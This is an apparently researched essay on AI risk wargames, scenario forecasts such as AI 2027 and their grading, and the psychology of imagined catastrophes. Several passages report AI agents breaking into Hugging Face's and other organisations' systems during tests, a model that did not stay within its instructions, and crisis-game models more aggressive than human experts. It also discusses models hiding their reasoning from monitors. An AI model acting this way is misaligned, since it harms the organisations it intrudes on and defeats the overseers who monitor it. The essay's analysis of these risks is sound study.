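The comparison is limited partly because GPT-5.2 played only four games without a deadline. Payne also built the deadlines into particular stories, such as a government fighting for survival, and acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the two. He thinks the deadline is the likelier explanation because each model behaved consistently across stories. A cleaner test would be to play each story twice and change only the deadline, which is fairly easy when the players are computer programs.

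A deadline in a game also differs from most real deadlines because the game ends before the rest of the world responds, so a model that is losing on the last turn may have nothing left to lose. In the specimen, the developer, its rival and everyone else must live in week 27 with what happened in week 26. Half of Payne's deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline, and some of that rush may have come from the rule that nothing afterwards counted.

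No people played these games, so the results may not apply to people. Payne cites an earlier experiment in which Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation. Unlike a model, a president might also expect to be in a city that the other side would bomb, and would need other people to carry out orders. People may well make worse decisions under time pressure too, but we can't learn that from these games. They are still a good reason to test an AI adviser with and without a deadline before relying on it, since a model that seems cautious in one setting may not be in the other.

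### Behaviour and opinion

RAND's researchers shaped the players' answers by choosing the crises, because people naturally ask for whatever would have helped in the crisis they have just been through. Robot Insurgency hides the attacker's identity for the whole first turn, so its players were always likely to ask for better ways to identify attackers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games in which an accident releases a virus made with AI. Participants in those games gave the highest priority to disease surveillance and early warning. The notetakers also look for capabilities and plans that players want, so every set of games produces a list of them.

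A request that comes up in very different crises is therefore better evidence than one that comes up in a single scenario, however often RAND repeats that scenario. The best example is the request for a way to judge an AI system without relying on its maker. The Robot Insurgency players wanted the government to be able to analyse the rogue agents quickly. In Two Moonshots, the players needed to know whether the company had really built AGI. The economic report recommends that governments evaluate advanced AI themselves, and the European officials wanted the same after having to rely on FlowGPT's developer for information. These exercises all used RAND's method, so they aren't fully independent, but the crises had little in common.

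The choice of players also matters. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency games, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In the third game, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. RAND invited officials whose offices dealt with AI or who had shown an interest in it, along with people its own experts recommended. It deliberately included some people without technical knowledge. Even so, a real committee would probably contain more people who had never thought about rogue AI and didn't believe in it. The European exercises are stronger in this respect because all their players were senior policymakers.

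None of the RAND reports describes a comparison group. The European result suggests an experiment that would include one, in which only half of the groups receive a one-page list of thresholds before the game. If the groups with the list agreed on a response much sooner, and an independent panel judged that response at least as good as the other groups', officials would have a good reason to write such lists. For now, they have only the opinion of players who had no list and thought one would have helped.

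Much of the evidence from RAND's games is the players' opinions. When players warn that AI will destroy jobs faster than governments can respond, they are making a forecast, and playing a two-hour game doesn't make it more accurate. Observers did see officials spend their time arguing about whether they were in a crisis, but that is only weak evidence of how a real cabinet would behave, since its members would have met before and would have staff to consult.

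The findings also reach readers through summaries and recollections. For the economic games, an AI tool combined the notes and people then checked the result. The lessons from Intelligence Rising concern behaviour, but they come from what three senior facilitators remembered and thought important. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that these facilitators also helped design the game and write the paper. Payne's record is much more complete, with every move and about 780,000 words of stated reasoning, but the players were AI models, not people.

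Rich Girven, who works on the "Day After" series, says that its goal is "not prediction but preparedness". By late 2025 his team had run 52 games, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours. It is fairer to judge the games by whether the players, or the departments they work for, later prepared better or decided faster than by whether a scenario such as a robot insurgency has come true. The published results don't show whether preparation or decision-making improved.

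### The companies' own drills

AI companies are running exercises too. *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), an October Axios story reprinted by Ya Libnan, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies privately working through what would follow a catastrophe caused by AI. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It might start when a group of AI agents escapes from an internal test, or when a criminal finds a new use for a model that is already available.

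These drills seem to focus on the political reaction. The planners assume that the Democrats will do well in the midterm elections and then try to shut down AI quickly, but will struggle. Members of Congress may not understand the technology, much of the economy depends on building data centres, and people have already downloaded open-weight models that no law can recall. The companies see no chance of new regulation for now. They want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after the first disaster, mainly by educating members of Congress beforehand.

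OpenAI confirmed that it runs "preparedness exercises" and said that it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Ya Libnan's reprint, many industry insiders believe a major event will happen within six to 12 months. The story doesn't give the number of drills, a list of players or any results, so outsiders can't judge the exercises as they can RAND's.

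Some of this preparation could be useful to everyone, because a legislature that first hears about open-weight models during a blackout will probably write a bad law. But the companies also have a strong interest in which law it writes. A drill whose scenario starts after the disaster can help a company defend itself in Congress without making the disaster less likely. RAND's players wanted the companies to help them analyse a rogue system and shut down infected machines within days. Officials and company engineers would have to play the same game to find out whether that is possible, with the engineers saying what they could switch off and how long it would take.

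## How have published AI scenarios compared with events?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face had to deal with a small, real version of the emergencies that RAND's players act out. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for people to download. With events like this to look back on, readers may ask whether the published scenarios have come true.

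Judging a scenario as simply right or wrong is too coarse, because it combines claims about dates, causes and how people respond, and some can be right while others are wrong. Each kind of error affects a different part of a plan. If the specimen's deadline falls in week 40 instead of week 26, the 30-week safeguard will be ready in time. If AI comes to automate research by a different route than the scenario describes, the safeguard may address the wrong danger. If the rival would have agreed to stop, a planner who relied on the scenario has wrongly ruled out a very good option.

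### "What 2026 Looks Like"

The scenario with the longest track record is an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He reviewed it in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Kokotajlo correctly predicted that 2025 would bring AI agents that could use a computer, browse the web and work for long periods, though he told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He expected developers to get there by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, but they used practice problems in maths, coding and web research instead. A safety researcher who trusted the essay and studied agents trained on Diplomacy would have prepared for the wrong kind of training, even though the timing was right.

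He correctly predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China, but he expected this in 2024 and it happened in 2022.

His worst miss was about behaviour. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet by 2026 into separate systems for separate political camps. He still thinks the technical methods he described are possible. In 2021, however, he had seen technology companies using their moderation rules to favour the left, and assumed that they would continue with better tools. Several of them stopped, and some changed sides. (He isn't certain that he was wrong, since the people who run covert propaganda don't publish their results.)

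*What 2026 Looks Like* has a reputation for uncanny accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right", then immediately lists exceptions. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) checks 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 more carefully. The grader judged 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong, though the printed totals for the last two groups are each one too low. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 of 9 predictions right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader also had the impression that technical predictions did better than predictions about society.

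A score of slightly over half is impressive for a story that its author never offered as a list of confident predictions. The figure is rough, though, because the grader spent about an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and counted remarks as vague as "The hype is building".

### What "65% of the pace" means

*AI 2027* was written partly so that people could check it against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a self-assessment from February 2026, judged that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule and that progress on the measurable ones had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

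To get such a figure, the grader gives each prediction a multiplier, which is 1 if progress kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it was half as fast. She then uses the average multiplier to stretch the rest of the scenario's timeline. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

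The result depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. To keep these from dominating, the group averaged by category and got 58–66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. If the group had used 84%, the stretched calendar would have ended in mid-2028, a year earlier.

The results also varied by measure, which an average hides. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software faults, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI can complete grew at either 1.04 times the predicted pace, which is on schedule, or 0.66 times, which is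 well behind. The lower figure comes from a comparison with the scenario's published graph, which contained an error.

The blog Second Thoughts pointed to an even lower score: the group had given itself only 17% on how much AI speeds up AI research, which the blog considered the most important part of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied that the score was low mainly because they now think AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had believed when they wrote the scenario. Progress from that lower starting point can match the predicted pace and still be behind the scenario. This matters to planners because a lower starting point delays events by a fixed amount of time, whereas a slower pace makes the delay grow every year.

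In July 2026 the AI Futures Project added a note changing 65% to "more like 75%", and in August it gave a range of 70–90%. The August figure and the earlier ones aren't directly comparable, because the group dropped some old predictions from the August calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow.

Even 65% doesn't necessarily mean the authors forecast badly. They chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, and their median dates were somewhat later. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the schedule was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. But one co-author, replying to *My AI Predictions for 2027*, put the scenario at about his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw roughly a four-in-five chance of slower progress.

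### Other people's marks

Outsiders have also graded *AI 2027*, with fairly similar results. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put events about a month behind the story, because the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. Five months of predicted progress had therefore taken six, about 83% of the predicted pace.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which is independent of the group that published AI 2027, follows 53 predictions from the scenario. By April 2026 it listed 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, but only 14 of those were confirmed. Another nine weren't yet testable, and 13 were "emerging", which could mean many things.

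The tracker reports that the dangers were arriving before the abilities that were supposed to produce them. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. In the tracker's reading, *AI 2027* has this happening about a year later, with a system called Agent-2. If the pattern is real, a government that waits for a high benchmark score before acting will act too late.

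Readers can easily be too generous, however, when they match a story to the news. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), written by forecasters who contributed some of the more cautious dates to the original project, describes striking parallels but finds a story hard to score. In one example, it compares a line in which the fictional company sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers" with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms. The politics are similar, but sidelining employees is quite different from blacklisting a whole company, and a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's decision.

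None of these grades covers the causal claim that matters most, that training could give a system like Agent-4 the wrong goals. A LessWrong reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a model as "aligned" the way they can grade a benchmark score, at least until something goes badly wrong. Even if revenue and data centres matched the story month by month, that would not show whether the claim about training is true.

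### Did the leading developer press on?

In its August grading, the group found several mistakes in its predictions of how people would respond. The largest was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey the group had chosen showed no progress, but AI seems much more prominent to the group than it did a year earlier, and it wonders if it picked the wrong measure. It had also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign that this had happened. It had imagined the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its domestic competitors, but the gap in early 2026 was more like zero to two months.

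The most important response in *AI 2027* is OpenBrain's decision to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending. Events in 2026 provide a first, imperfect comparison.

Fortune (2026) reported that in July Hugging Face detected and contained an intrusion by OpenAI's agents, and told the police, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own testing. Vitalik Buterin had complained that the victims in *AI 2027* hardly defend themselves. Hugging Face defended itself quite well, though against agents far weaker than the scenario's Agent-4.

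OpenAI then did slow down, pausing part of its training for two weeks in August and keeping its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, according to its statement *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic had a similar problem. Anadolu Agency reported that the company had admitted that badly configured tests led to real break-ins (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

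So two leading companies paused some of their work while their competitors were closer behind than OpenBrain's rival is in the story. This is weak evidence that a developer in a close race can pause, because the pauses were partial and each company could see that the other was in trouble too. Neither had a system that was making its research 50 times faster, so they lost far less by pausing than OpenBrain would have.

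They also started again quickly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September. Six days later, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no company had good enough safeguards to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Experts told Fortune that a company can't credibly slow down alone, and that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that bind everyone at once. The companies' conduct in August fits a narrower version of that view, in which a company can stop alone for a few weeks but not for a year.

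An option that stays open for two weeks is useful only if somebody has a safeguard that can be completed in that time. The 10-week audit in the specimen would not have fitted into OpenAI's August pause.

Later in September OpenAI went further and paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its instructions.

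The training pauses came after agents had got into places they shouldn't have. The shelving is different because OpenAI acted on internal tests before the public had the model, although the summer's incidents had probably made it more cautious. Anthropic also acted early with Mythos Preview in April. According to FutureSearch, it restricted the model to about 40 organisations for defensive use. The head of the team that tested it estimated that competitors would have similar abilities within six to 18 months, which gives defenders a limited period to repair their software.

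### Talks and chips

Governments moved more slowly. On 9 July, two days before the intrusion began, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the AI Futures Project's call for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. In late September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

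About ten weeks after the harm, that creates an option that doesn't exist in the race ending. But agreeing to report incidents to each other is very different from agreeing to stop, and neither country had accepted inspectors.

The competition continued during the talks. In late November, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) noted that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had stopped shipping them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The United States had tightened its rules to keep China from using chips in other countries' data centres. Nvidia had already halted sales to China. The digest also cited a report that advanced Nvidia chips had nonetheless turned up in at least two Chinese data centres.

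The specimen included no chip suppliers. In this case, a government was delaying chip deliveries, as an emergency planner might want, but it was doing so to hold back a rival rather than to slow everyone down. A planner can conclude that governments have this power and that some chips get through anyway. The case doesn't show whether a government would use the power on its own leading company.

### Why there is no success rate

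Kokotajlo's record is good enough that people reasonably take his later work more seriously. But they can't use it to estimate how often scenarios of this kind come true, since being right is part of why they heard of him. If 64 people each published a scenario containing six yes-or-no guesses, and decided each guess by tossing a coin, on average one of them would get all six right. Five years later, people would mostly have heard of that one.

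Some reviews record which predictions missed. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's view that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an AI model would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and none did. *Situational Awareness* (2026) is a scorecard for a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong.

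Surveys provide a fairer record than scenarios, since everyone answers the same questions in advance and the failures stay in the results. In one survey about 2025, forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. *AI 2027* was therefore not alone in being too optimistic about benchmarks, so that error is weaker evidence about scenarios as a method.

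Counting many predictions from one scenario doesn't solve the problem either, because they aren't separate tests. Many of the 53 predictions in the tracker depend on the same few assumptions, such as how fast spending on AI grows, so they will tend to succeed or fail together.

People may also act on what they read. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims that AGI is close, noted that Vice President JD Vance says he read *AI 2027*. If a reader in that position helps to arrange talks with China, the race ending becomes less likely, and a grader will mark the scenario as less accurate because it helped prevent what it warned about. Scenarios could also make a race more likely. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus argues that such stories give more power to the companies racing hardest towards AGI. The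 timing of the September talks does not show which effect was larger, or whether there was any effect.

The AI Futures Project has removed part of this difficulty. Since August 2026, it has forecast dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. This is clearer than before, when some of its forecasters made this assumption and others had hardly thought about it. But if the pauses grow longer or the talks lead to a real slowdown, the assumption will be false and nobody will be able to grade the dates.

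## Does imagining a catastrophe make it seem more likely?

Readers who can't judge a scenario's dates may well decide how seriously to take it by how real it felt to read. The AI Futures Project warns that this feeling of realism can make scenario writers too confident. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely, mostly with students and with events far less dramatic than a global catastrophe.

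### Imagining a Carter victory

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this before the 1976 American presidential election. He asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter win rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford win, although neither group had learned anything new about the race. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the effect didn't appear in their predictions of the team's record.

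Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Students he asked to explain the event as well as imagine it answered no differently from those who only imagined it, which counted against the earlier view that people persuaded themselves by inventing explanations. If AI scenarios work the same way, an unexplained image of a ruined city might raise a reader's estimate of the risk about as much as a careful account of how it was ruined.

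Imagining an event can also affect what people do. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) had people imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and found that they came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The exercise also changed how people later responded to requests. *Imagine Before You Decide* (2025) reported that people who imagine an option become more likely to choose it. An official who writes a scenario in which her policy works may therefore like the policy better, even if writing it gave her no new evidence for the policy. It is still unclear whether imagining several options would remove this effect.

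Imagining an event does not always make it seem more likely. D'Argembeau (2025), in *Belief in occurrence as a key ingredient of episodic future thinking*, reviews newer work on events in people's own lives. In that work, people's belief that an event will happen depends mainly on how well it fits what they know about themselves and their plans, and less on how vividly they imagine it. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023), in *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, found that repeatedly imagining an event raised belief in it if people had been unsure, but not if they already expected it or thought it implausible. Szpunar and Schacter (2012), in *Get real*, found that repeatedly imagining an encounter with another person made it seem more plausible if it was emotional, but not if it was neutral.

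An AI catastrophe is emotional and, for many readers, uncertain, so one would expect repetition to matter. Readers also have no experience of AI takeovers to check such a scenario against, as they do with everyday events. In experiments that D'Argembeau describes, about 65% of the events people imagined for their coming week or month happened, and how strongly people believed in an event helped predict whether it would. None of these experiments used an AI scenario, so they can't show how much *AI 2027* moves its readers.

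Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017) cite evidence that repeatedly imagining how a past event could have gone differently can make the alternative seem less plausible. A company that often discusses how much worse its last incident could have been might therefore become less worried about that outcome.

### A better story can have worse odds

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable. If B is a flood and A is an earthquake that causes it, then

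P(A and B) ≤ P(B),

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which B happens. People who judge the combination to be likelier are committing the conjunction fallacy.

In April 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others estimated the chance of a California earthquake that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000. The average estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

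Professionals made a bigger error. That July, the same researchers questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. The other group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

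The forecasters have a reasonable defence. Someone who hadn't thought of Poland learned from the question how relations could plausibly collapse, and could sensibly raise her estimate. In that case, the other group's 0.14% was too low because they had forgotten Poland. A detailed scenario can therefore correct an estimate that was too low, as well as inflate one.

That defence doesn't work when the same person answers both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. People also made the error when money was at stake. In another experiment, 125 students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it turned up in 20 rolls of a die. 65% chose a sequence that contained a shorter one on offer, even though the shorter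 one had to come up whenever the longer one did.

These results don't show how often people make the mistake in ordinary life, because the researchers designed their problems to provoke it. But one of the problems closely resembles scenario writing. Students read about a smuggler under police investigation and ranked four possible conclusions, with 1 as the most likely. "Killed one of his employees" had an average rank of 3.17. A different group, whose version added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, ranked that conclusion as more likely, at 2.90 on average.

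A killing with a particular motive can't be more likely than a killing for any reason. The repaired version of the 26-week specimen gave both company heads a motive for pressing on, which made the story more convincing but, strictly speaking, less likely. The motives still belong in the story, but they aren't evidence that the crisis will happen.

### Ten steps at 90 per cent

A long scenario can feel likely because each step seems likely after the one before. If a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance given that all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

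0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35,

or about 35%. With steps at 95% it would be 60%, and with steps at 80% only 11%. Few readers could say whether a step in *AI 2027* deserves 80% or 95%, but over ten steps the choice changes the answer by a factor of more than five.

The same arithmetic applies to plans for preventing a catastrophe. A safety plan may require, for example, that the company notices the danger in time, that its tests work, and that its AI systems can do useful safety research. If the plan has eight such conditions, and each has a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold, the plan has a 43% chance of working. This may surprise the people who wrote the plan, because they have agreed that each condition will probably hold.

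Tversky and Kahneman identified this danger in using scenarios to judge probability. A plan usually succeeds through a sequence of likely steps, which makes a good story. Its failure may be just as probable, but it could come from any of many unlikely accidents, and no single story covers them all. So an AI company that rehearses how its plan will succeed is likely to become too confident in it.

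One remedy is to have several measures that depend on different conditions. Three measures that each have a 50% chance of working give an 87.5% chance that at least one will work if they fail independently, but they often won't. Marius Hobbhahn's plan for 2027 relies mainly on monitoring the readable reasoning of AI models. If three safeguards all depend on that reasoning being honest, a model that learns to hide its reasons may defeat all three at once, and the chance that at least one works falls back to 50%.

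Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's conditions can also underestimate the plan's value, because it assumes that the plan fails completely if any condition is false. A late audit or a leaky security system may still do some good. Before multiplying, a planner should separate the conditions the plan needs from those that merely help.

### Many routes to the same disaster

Someone who calculates that the story in *AI 2027* is very unlikely has shown little about the chance of an AI catastrophe, because a catastrophe could happen in many other ways. If 20 stories end in the same disaster, no two of them can both come true, and each has a 2% chance, then the chance of the disaster is 40%. Ruling out one story lowers that chance to 38%.

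Each added detail makes a story less probable, but the strongest reply is that a detailed story can show readers a route to an outcome they would otherwise have missed. The forecasters in Istanbul who considered only a suspension of relations between the United States and the Soviet Union may have failed to think of the routes that led there. A single vivid scenario can therefore distort a reader's judgement both by making its own route seem too likely and by drawing attention away from the others.

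But the reply doesn't supply the 20 stories. Each needs its own argument, and many will share a premise. Every route in Cappelen and colleagues' case for catastrophe requires AI to become extremely powerful, so showing that it never will would rule them all out. They also describe four survival stories, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is about 6%. If that figure is 90% for each story, the chance of destruction is about 66%.

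People who split a claim into stages like this often set the figures too low, because they judge each stage as it looks today instead of assuming that the earlier stages have happened. In the specimen, a sceptic might give a 50% chance to the premise that the rival keeps going whatever the developer does. But if the developer is about to automate its own research, and the rival knows the date and is only eight weeks behind, 80% may be more reasonable. Six premises at 50% give the whole specimen a chance of less than 2%, while six at 80% give it 26%. A sceptic can also lower the total by splitting the story into more stages and giving none of them more than 90%, even those that are almost certain.

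Tversky and Kahneman cite earlier studies in which people judged combinations of events to be more probable than their own estimates for the separate events implied. Either the estimate for the combination was too high or the estimates for the separate events were too low, and experiments don't settle which error is more common in arguments about AI. A reader who finds this gap in her own judgement of a scenario therefore shouldn't automatically trust the figure she gets by multiplying her estimates for each stage. She should reconsider the stage she would defend least confidently.

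Imagining many ways that events could unfold can also distort people's estimates. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied the predictions of political experts and had some of them work through different scenarios. The best forecasters were generally open-minded "foxes" rather than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. But CXO Advisory, which summarises the book for investors, notes that open-mindedness can lead people to give competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. For example, an expert who can see how a country might break up, reform or carry on as before might give the three outcomes probabilities of 40%, 50% and 60%, which total 150%.

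### It is week 27, and the plan has failed

Imagination can also reduce overconfidence. In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has already failed spectacularly and tries to explain why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) recommends this to managers because people who doubt a plan are often reluctant to say so while everyone else is enthusiastic. After the leader describes the plan and announces its failure, each member writes down reasons alone. They then take turns reading them out, and the project manager uses the list to improve the plan. In one military project, a man who had been silent until then revealed that the software wouldn't run properly on the laptops soldiers used in the field.

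Klein supported the method with a study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), which he said showed that it "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study measured how many reasons people gave, not whether they were correct. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons, and a team gains nothing by listing 13 causes of failure instead of ten if the extra three are poor.

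Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak and compared how five ways of evaluating it affected their confidence. Imagining that the plan had failed, known as a premortem, lowered confidence about twice as much as listing its advantages and disadvantages, or its disadvantages alone. When the students went on to suggest solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a university's plan for changing passwords after a security breach. Again, imagining failure lowered confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task.

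Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. The students who imagined failure may have come to expect it only because they had imagined it, as Carroll's students did with a Carter victory. A premortem on a good plan could make its supporters abandon it for no good reason.

Better evidence comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes in detail. Teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams did a premortem, and others brainstormed. A panel of senior academics then judged the risks without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams had found more risks that the panel considered both original and plausible. They had also found more of the unexpected problems that occurred in the real project the exercise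 was based on. These results are much closer to what Klein claimed for the 1989 study.

Even a good list of risks may not change what people do. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence. But people who did one were also more inclined to blame their imagined failures on luck, the weather and other things outside their control, and they did no more to improve their results than the other participants.

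This is a warning for anyone using the method on AI risk, where there are always outsiders to blame. Staff at the specimen's developer could fill a page with the rival's recklessness and the legislature's delays without changing their own plan. The facilitator could ask everyone to include at least two causes within the company's control, such as an audit that started late or a manager who ignored a test result. Researchers would still need to test whether this led to more action.

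### Estimating before reading

The easiest precaution is to write down a probability before opening a scenario and another after finishing it. Keysor and colleagues measured the change in their students' confidence this way. Doing so probably won't stop the story from influencing the reader, but it lets her see how much her estimate changed and ask why. She has a reason to change it if she has learned, for example, that AI companies use their best systems internally for months before releasing them, but she should probably return to the first figure if she mainly remembers how the people died.

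A reader could also write down which real events would change her mind, and by how much. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised the foxes (experts who draw on many ideas), they changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount their own earlier probabilities required. The figure for the hedgehogs (experts who rely on one big idea) was 19%. So a reader may react too strongly to an invented catastrophe and too weakly to news of a real accident.

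The wording of a question matters as well. Tversky and Kahneman tried four versions of the heart-attack problem:

| What students estimated | Share who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages of men with heart attacks, and with heart attacks and over 55 | 65% |
| The same, but first the percentage over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, but first the number over 55 | 11% |

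For an AI scenario, this suggests asking for counts, both for individual events and for the whole scenario. Out of 1,000 possible next decades, in how many does a leading company discover that its best system may have the wrong goals? In how many does it discover this and keep using the system? This wording makes it fairly obvious that the second number can't be larger than the first.

The method will probably work less well for AI than for heart attacks, because nobody can survey 1,000 decades as they could 1,000 people. Tversky and Kahneman also had much less success in correcting people's judgements about Linda, an imaginary woman whose description suggested she was a feminist. Most readers thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A scenario with a reckless chief executive invites the same kind of judgement, since readers will expect him to act recklessly.

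Reading several contrasting scenarios should help too, though the evidence is less direct. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved forecast accuracy by 6–11% in four-year tournaments. Collins calls this a rare exception in *Better forecasting*, since there is little evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions. One version of the training taught people to consider the best and worst cases, question their assumptions, and check that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%. Because people learned these techniques together, the improvement doesn't show how much the contrasting cases contributed.

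When there are several scenarios, their probabilities must add up to 100%, because otherwise each new story can raise the total. A reader might compare the two endings of *AI 2027* with a scenario in which progress stalls and another in which governments agree to slow down. She should divide 100 points among these four and a fifth option, "something else". If she first gives the four scenarios 30 points each, she has already assigned 120 and must lower some of them. The fifth option needs a generous share, because the other four describe only futures that somebody has written down.

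## What goes wrong when a premise leaves few options?

A reader can divide her 100 points sensibly and still reach a terrible decision, because a scenario also contains premises about what people can do. If the author rules out every action except one, that action will look justified however much harm it does. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about a similar case outside AI.

### The ticking bomb

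A terrorist has hidden a bomb in a city. The police have caught him, the bomb will go off within hours, and he refuses to say where it is. May they torture him?

International law bans torture without exception. Mayerfeld traces the standard wording of the ban to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, and notes that the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration against torture in 1975. He adds that people who want to relax the ban to fight terrorism invariably appeal to the ticking bomb. According to the Prindle Institute (2022), an American ethics centre, the senior politicians Boris Johnson and Theresa May were among those who used such cases in evidence to a British parliamentary committee to defend the possibility of authorising torture.

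The story takes a lot for granted:

- the prisoner is guilty, and the police are certain of it;
- there really is a bomb, and he knows where it is;
- torture will make him tell the truth in time;
- nothing else will find the bomb;
- the police will torture this one man, and nothing bad will follow from it later.

For someone who judges actions by their results, a harmful act is worth doing only if

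p × (s − a) > c.

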